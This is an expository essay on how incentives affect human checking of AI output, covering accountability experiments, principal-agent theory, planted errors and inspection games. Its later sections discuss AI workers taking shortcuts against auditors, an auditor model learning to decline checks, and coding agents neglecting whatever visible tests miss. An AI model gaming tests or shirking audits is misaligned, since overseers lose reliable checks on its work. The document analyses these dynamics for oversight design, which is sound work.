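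Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a second explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after the centre withdrew the fine. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also covered only ten centres in one city and one level of fine. A fine of 200 shekels might well have made parents punctual, so the result is evidence only against small fines.

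The reliance rule shows why this finding could matter for operators, although none of these parents was supervising an AI. Suppose the operator from the first example takes pride in careful work, worth 1.5 pence for each problem solved. This outweighs the penny of effort, so the operator accepts only advice that is at least 88% likely to be right. The employer then introduces a fine of 2 pence for each wrong decision. If the fine leads the operator to treat errors as a matter of money and the pride disappears, the threshold falls to 0.8 − 1/(6 + 2), or 67.5%, and the operator checks less even though the stakes are higher. A larger fine would bring the threshold back towards 80%, but no fine could restore it to 88%.

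### Answering for the method or for the result

Many operators earn a fixed salary, with no bonuses or fines for individual decisions, but they may still have to answer to someone for their work. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for their results, from process accountability, where they must justify how they did the task.

Early experiments favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their method judged more consistently than those who expected to be evaluated on accuracy, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but doesn't tell the player how to hit.

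De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, showed that the advantage depends on the task. De Langhe's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Contingencies*, describes the experiments in detail. In one experiment, 131 students predicted the popularity of mobile phones that differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. They made 120 predictions on a scale from 0 to 8 and learned the right answer after each. Half expected to be interviewed about their method, and the other half expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

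For some students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, so one colour was always worth 3 points more than the other. For the rest, the effect of each feature depended on the phone's other features, so the same change of colour could raise one phone's popularity from 1 to 7 and lower another's from 7 to 1.

On the simple task, students who had to justify their method had a typical error about 0.21 points smaller than students who were accountable for accuracy, whose error was roughly 1.5 points. The difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. On the complex task, the error of students who justified their method was 0.04 points larger, a difference well within the range of chance. In a second experiment with 87 students, justifying the method gave an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations on the simple task and none on the complex one. The benefit on the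 simple task came from students who scored lower on a test of analytical reasoning. Those who scored higher did equally well under either kind of accountability.

De Langhe and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of making a judgement. A person can work out a rule for each feature and add up the effects, or can remember similar cases and how they turned out. Having to justify a method encourages people to look for rules, but such rules work only if the features have separate effects. A developer who has to explain each approval might similarly check a patch change by change, and miss two changes that are harmless on their own but together charge customers twice.

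These two experiments had no group that was free of accountability, so they can't show whether having to justify a method helped people or having to answer for accuracy held them back. Hoffmann's *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* gives some reason to doubt that justification does much by itself. In two experiments, one with each kind of task, participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. This changed neither their accuracy nor how they made their judgements. It only lowered their confidence on the trials they had to justify.

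### Ten months of forecasting

Participants in these experiments had little time to learn, and the researchers always knew the right answer. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 volunteers who spent ten months estimating the probabilities of future world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The volunteers could update their answers to the 137 questions until each question closed.

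All the forecasters in the main comparison took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for accuracy, for method, or for both equally. Half of the method score came from measures of activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written reasoning was.

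The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast, measured by a Brier score from 0 (perfect) to 2. It also shows how often people changed their own forecast after reading a forecaster's reasoning.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom rows is 0.23 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on the early questions, and those held accountable for accuracy pulled ahead on the later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected those held accountable for method to lead at first and fall behind later. For individuals, the gap averaged only 0.018 over the whole season. It may be larger for the group averages because people who follow the same guidelines closely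 tend to make similar mistakes, which don't cancel out in an average.

Forecasters who were held accountable for their method wrote more persuasive explanations, but not more accurate ones. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. An organisation that relies on people learning from each other might still accept slightly worse forecasts to get explanations that colleagues act on.

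A separate comparison suggests that having any accountability mattered more than the kind of accountability. Forecasters with no accountability scored 0.41, while a group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28. The groups were not well matched, because the unaccountable forecasters had received no training. However, Chang and colleagues found that training made no measurable difference among other forecasters who were accountable for accuracy, so the difference in training is a less likely explanation for the gap.

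### Why the studies point in different directions

Part of the disagreement is about guidance. Chang and colleagues gave everyone the same course, so the forecasters held accountable for accuracy had a method to start from and were free to depart from it. A developer who has a good checklist and is responsible for results is in a similar position.

The two groups' feedback differed in timing as well as subject. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while those held accountable for method received a monthly score. Everyone learned how the events had turned out, but the more frequent scores may have helped people see which of their habits worked.

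The method score was also an imperfect guide. Forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in every group, yet the group with the strongest reason to use them did worst. Frequent updating, for example, may have correlated with accuracy in earlier years because people who followed the news closely updated often and forecast well. Rewarding updates doesn't necessarily make anyone follow the news more closely. The researchers withheld the score's exact formula, which would have made deliberate gaming harder, but forecasters could still have tried to look diligent.

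Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe how holding people accountable for results or for method can go wrong. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Intelligence analysts who answer for accuracy could similarly ask for more easy questions, or insist that a failed prediction was right but early. Those who answer for method can turn it into a ritual that protects them from criticism, and spend their effort convincing superiors that they are rigorous.

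Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, add that people respond to what a rule implies about them. In political debates, people tend to want those they distrust held strictly accountable for results, and those they trust held accountable for their method, which allows for bad luck. A developer who suddenly has to answer for every faulty patch may take this as a sign of distrust, a reaction that laboratory experiments with strangers are unlikely to capture.

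The forecasters and most of the students in these studies had no AI to rely on. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested people who had an automated aid in a simulated flight task. The aid sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong action, but participants could check other instruments. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations. Participants could catch the aid's mistakes because the other instruments were reliable, whereas a developer reviewing an AI's patch may have only tests written by the same AI to check it against.

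## When to pay for results and when for method

An employer can seldom see how carefully someone worked, so pay has to depend on something that care influences, such as the result, a log of the work or a later reviewer's verdict. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies hidden effort, helps decide which to use.

### When luck swamps effort

Suppose a careful review of a patch takes the developer effort worth £5. The review raises the chance of a month without billing complaints only from 70% to 75%, because most complaints come from faults at the bank. The company also has a log showing whether the developer tested the patch on a leap-year date. Developers run this test in 90% of careful reviews and 20% of careless ones.

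A bonus makes care worthwhile once the bonus, multiplied by the gap between the two percentages, covers the £5.

| Condition for the bonus | Careful | Careless | Smallest bonus | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month without complaints | 75% | 70% | £100 | £75 |
| Logged test | 90% | 20% | £7.14 | £6.43 |
| Both | 67.5% | 14% | £9.35 | £6.31 |

Basing pay on the log is far cheaper than basing it on the result, and using both is slightly cheaper still if luck affects the two independently. This is an example of the informativeness principle. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) proved that any additional information about an agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract. Even a record of the bank's faults would help, although the developer can't influence them, because it would show which complaints are weak evidence about the review.

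For an employer who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom's best contract sets the pay s(x) for each result x so that

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a).

Here U′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, f(x, a) is the probability of result x at effort a, and fₐ is how fast that probability changes with effort. The constants λ and μ depend on what the agent could earn elsewhere and on the cost of effort. Pay therefore rises with how strongly a result indicates effort, which may have little to do with the result's value to the company.

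In Holmstrom's example, a repairer's effort determines how long a machine runs on average. If the employer could observe effort, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. When the employer sees only the running time x, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)², and effort falls to 1/2. The repairer then gets only 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once, even if the repair was as careful as agreed.

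Better information is valuable in this model because the agent dislikes such risk. If the developer didn't mind risk, the company could offer the £100 bonus and cut the base salary by £70, so care would cost it only £5 on average. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk neutral. The savings in the table arise for a different reason. IOUs are ruled out, so the company must pay the bonus on top of a salary it can't cut.

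The company must also decide how good a record has to be to earn the bonus. *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* (Patty and Penn, 2025) shows that the rule that produces the most effort is almost never the one that rewards effort most accurately. If 90% of developers are careful and a certain review score is twice as common among careless ones, 82% of the developers with that score are still careful. Paying for the score is therefore usually fair, but it weakens the incentive to be careful because careless developers are more likely to get it. In the paper's model, the two rules are the same only when exactly half the workers make the effort.

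### The part of the job that nobody measures

Holmstrom's repairer chooses only how hard to work, but a developer who earns £7.14 for a logged test can run the test without reading the patch, which makes the log much weaker evidence of care. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which several tasks compete for the same attention. One of its examples is paying teachers for pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

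The same thing can happen to a developer who works eight hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The company asks for four hours of fixing bugs and four of reviewing. If each kind of work is useful only alongside the other, we might measure the value as the product of the hours, 4 × 4 = 16. Now the company adds a small bonus for each bug fixed but none for reviewing. The developer spends all eight hours fixing bugs, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might persuade the developer to work ten hours, but the value would still be zero.

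A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it. But a fixed wage works only if the developer will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the job. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, and should restrict them most when the desired work is hard to measure. They predict, for example, that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, one developer could fix bugs for a bonus while another reviews patches for a salary. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance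 and Beyond* (2016), describes a shift in Holmstrom's own thinking from a focus on performance pay to this broader view of incentives.

### When the AI is nearly always right

Paying an operator for correct answers becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Let p be the AI's error rate, c the cost of checking an answer, and R the payment for each correct final answer. If checking catches every error, an operator who checks earns R − c, while one who accepts the AI's answer earns (1 − p)R on average. Checking is worthwhile when

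R ≥ c/p.

If a check costs the operator 10 pence of effort, the payment must be at least £1 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, £10 at 1% and £100 at 0.1%. The company pays this for nearly every task, including all those the AI got right without help.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, call this incentive collapse and extend earlier work by Bastani and Cachon. In their model, the operator chooses an effort e, which costs c(e) and catches an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)), so with a payment of R per correct answer, the best effort satisfies

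R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where the dashes mean the effect of a little more effort. Keeping effort constant as p falls again requires R to grow as 1/p.

Their general theorem covers any payment that rises with the number of correct answers, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy. To sustain a given effort, the average payment must be at least

u⁻¹(C × log(1/p)),

where C depends on the effort required and u⁻¹ converts the operator's satisfaction back into money. For someone who values every pound equally, the bound is simply C × log(1/p). Cutting errors from 10% to 1% doubles it.

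The proof of this theorem requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by paying for batches. With an error rate of 1%, an operator who checks nothing has a 36.6% chance of getting 100 answers all correct. Checking them all costs £10 of effort and makes success certain, so a bonus of £15.77 for a perfect batch is enough to make checking worthwhile. That is about 16 pence per answer instead of £10. But the employer would have to verify all 100 answers, one slip would cost the operator the whole bonus, and the batches would have to grow as the AI improved.

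Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. With probability ρ, the company replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one that it already knows how to correct, and pays the operator a bonus b for correcting it. Checking is worthwhile when ρb ≥ c. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a £2 bonus covers the 10 pence of effort and costs the company 10 pence per task on average, however accurate the AI is. An ordinary test question wouldn't work as well, because the AI would usually answer it correctly and the operator could accept the answer without checking.

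The planted errors must be hard to spot without doing the check, because operators who could recognise them would check only those tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes, which have the advantage of being real. A company that planted bugs in patches would also have to make sure that none reached customers.

In tests on a survey taken after the 2020 US election and on protein data, the method produced equally precise estimates for about 80% and 70% less money than the comparison methods. No people took part in these tests. A formula determined the operators' effort, so the savings depend on whether real operators would respond as the formula assumes.

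### When reviewers change the work

When several people revise a report before anyone can judge it, the final version may be weak evidence of the first author's care. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026) compares two ways of paying that author. Under outcome evaluation, the employer learns the truth and pays a bonus if the final report is correct. Under process evaluation, the employer compares the first and final reports and pays a bonus if they agree. This second bonus depends only on whether the first author's conclusion survived review, whereas a process penalty scores the steps of the work.

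Let Δ be the amount by which high effort raises the chance that the first report is correct, and let κ be the cost of that effort. Reviewers keep a correct first report correct with probability S (preservation) and correct a wrong one with probability R (repair).

High effort replaces some wrong first reports with correct ones. Each replacement raises the chance of a correct final report from R to S, and the chance of agreement from 1 − R to S. The smallest bonuses that make effort worthwhile are therefore

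outcome bonus = κ / [Δ(S − R)]

process bonus = κ / [Δ(S + R − 1)].

If both denominators are positive, the process bonus is smaller when R is above one half. Agreement is then good evidence of care, because reviewers would probably have corrected a mistake.

In Ye's numerical example, high effort raises the first report's accuracy from 55% to 65%. Each reviewer sees only the previous recommendation and one new piece of evidence. The table shows a rescaled version of the example, in which effort costs £5 and the employer can't pay a bonus above £200.

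| Number of reviewers | Chance of repair | Outcome bonus | Process bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | £88 | £276 |
| 2 | 45% | £133 | £185 |
| 3 | 53% | £185 | £154 |
| 5 | 61% | £311 | £130 |
| 10 | 69% | £750 | £111 |

With more reviewers, the final report becomes almost as accurate when the first report was wrong as when it was right. The outcome bonus then rewards the author mostly for the reviewers' work, and from the fourth reviewer onwards the bonus exceeds the limit. Mistakes also become less likely to survive, so agreement is stronger evidence that the first report was right.

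The comparison reverses if reviewers copy the first report. They are then certain to agree, so their agreement provides no information, whereas the final result depends entirely on the first author. This could easily happen when reviewers trust the author, or an AI, so much that their own evidence never changes their minds.

An employer who can compare the first report directly with the truth needs a bonus of only κ/Δ, or £50, however many reviewers there are. Keeping the first report is therefore worthwhile if someone will eventually learn the right answer. Ye also assumes that the author reports whatever the investigation finds, but a bonus for agreement might tempt authors to write what they expect reviewers to accept.

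The employer can also pay partway through a job. *Midterm Review* (2026) finds that waiting for the final result is better when the employer can offer large payments, but an interim review is better when the limit on payments is tight. A good review can then earn the worker better prospects for the rest of the job. A later review is based on more information but leaves less of the job to use as a reward.

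### Penalties and the auditor's reason to look

The auditor may need an incentive too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worker and an auditor who respond to each other. In the version below, the worker normally earns 10 points but loses 10 if caught taking a shortcut. The shortcut is worth 5 points to the worker whether or not the worker is caught. The auditor earns 10 points for catching a shortcut and loses 2 for each check.

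| | Auditor looks | Auditor doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | Worker 10, auditor −2 | Worker 10, auditor 0 |
| Shortcut | Worker −5, auditor 8 | Worker 15, auditor 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, the worker does better to be careful. But if the worker is always careful, the auditor does better to stop checking, which makes the shortcut attractive again. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

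If the auditor looks with probability a, a shortcut is worth 15 − 20a points to the worker on average, which equals the 10 points for careful work when a = 25%. If the worker is careful with probability m, looking is worth 10(1 − m) − 2 to the auditor on average, which is zero when m = 80%. The worker therefore takes shortcuts 20% of the time.

If the penalty rises so that a caught worker loses 30 points instead of 10, the worker at first takes fewer shortcuts. But the auditor then finds fewer and checks less often, until a = 12.5%. The worker ends up taking shortcuts 20% of the time, as before, because that rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. With fewer checks, undetected shortcuts rise from 15% of all work to 17.5%.

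Agarwal and colleagues give the general solution:

chance of careful work = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor earns r_catch for catching misbehavior, loses r_audit for each audit and loses r_fp for each false alarm. The worker gains Ω from misbehaving and earns r_A normally or r_M if caught. In the example, doubling r_catch or halving r_audit would raise careful work to 90%.

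An employer can also set the audit rate instead of leaving it to the auditor. If a rule requires audits of a random 30% of the work, a shortcut is worth 9 points at the original penalty, so the worker does better by being careful. Heavier penalties would then deter shortcuts more strongly without reducing the number of audits. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which a judge reviews a random share of the answers that the auditor didn't flag.

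Their experiments also tested changing the rewards throughout training. One copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs or declined, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on the pair's recent performance. On held-out problems, the share with a wrong attempt fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and was 62.2% when the researchers trained only the copy that wrote programs.

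Most of this improvement seems to have come from declining more often. When the trained model had to attempt every problem, 58% of its programs on similar problems failed. It did decline selectively, since 86% of its forced attempts at problems it would have declined were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it attempted and failed 56.8% of the problems, compared with 84.0% after training with fixed 1-or-0 rewards, but it also solved fewer problems overall.

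With the other fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time at one point in training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the programmer's improvement, as their theory predicts. But at the end of training the programmer still made wrong attempts at 59.8% of held-out problems, so the auditor had plenty of bugs to catch. A simpler explanation is that the auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but nothing for declining when there was a bug. An auditor that struggled to write good tests would have learned to decline, much like the models that stopped answering questions when errors were heavily penalized. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each training method only once.

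### What carries over to a trained model

When Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to behave in some way, they mean only that training makes that behaviour more likely. The model has no salary to lose, and awarding it a million points costs its developer no more than awarding one. The arguments about expensive bonuses and dislike of risk therefore don't apply directly.

The value of good information does carry over, because a noisy reward takes more data to learn from. In the patch-review example, measuring the effect of care to the same relative precision would take about 300 times as many attempts with complaints as with the log. A similar problem arises with Ye's result. If other models correct a model's first draft before anyone scores it, the final score barely distinguishes good drafts from bad ones, and a larger bonus wouldn't change that.

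Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem carries over to AI systems most easily, since they note that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. A coding agent trained on visible tests will tend to neglect whatever the tests miss if that work competes with passing them. An employer can reduce this kind of neglect by paying a fixed wage, but that has no equivalent in training, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The developer has to leave the measured task out of training, find a way to score the neglected part, or impose a hard limit.

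Incentive collapse takes a different form when a model learns to review another AI's answers and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. If the other AI is right 99% of the time, 99 problems in 100 provide no signal about whether checking helps. Planting errors in 5% of the problems would make useful problems about six times as common.

A trained model has no built-in penalty for effort, but a charge for time or tool use can add one. If the model can check another AI's answers and 1% of them are wrong, the bonus for a correct answer must then be at least 100 times the charge for a check to make checking worthwhile. Dividing advantages by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts makes this worse, as it does with length charges. If half the attempts at every problem include a check, those attempts get an advantage of −1 on the 99 problems in 100 where the other AI was right and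 +1 on the one where it was wrong, however large the bonus.

The inspection game applies only if the auditor also keeps learning. If a developer freezes the auditor's weights or fixes the share of work it examines, heavier penalties don't reduce the auditing. But a frozen auditor can't adapt to new tricks, and a human auditor who rarely finds anything may still stop looking carefully.
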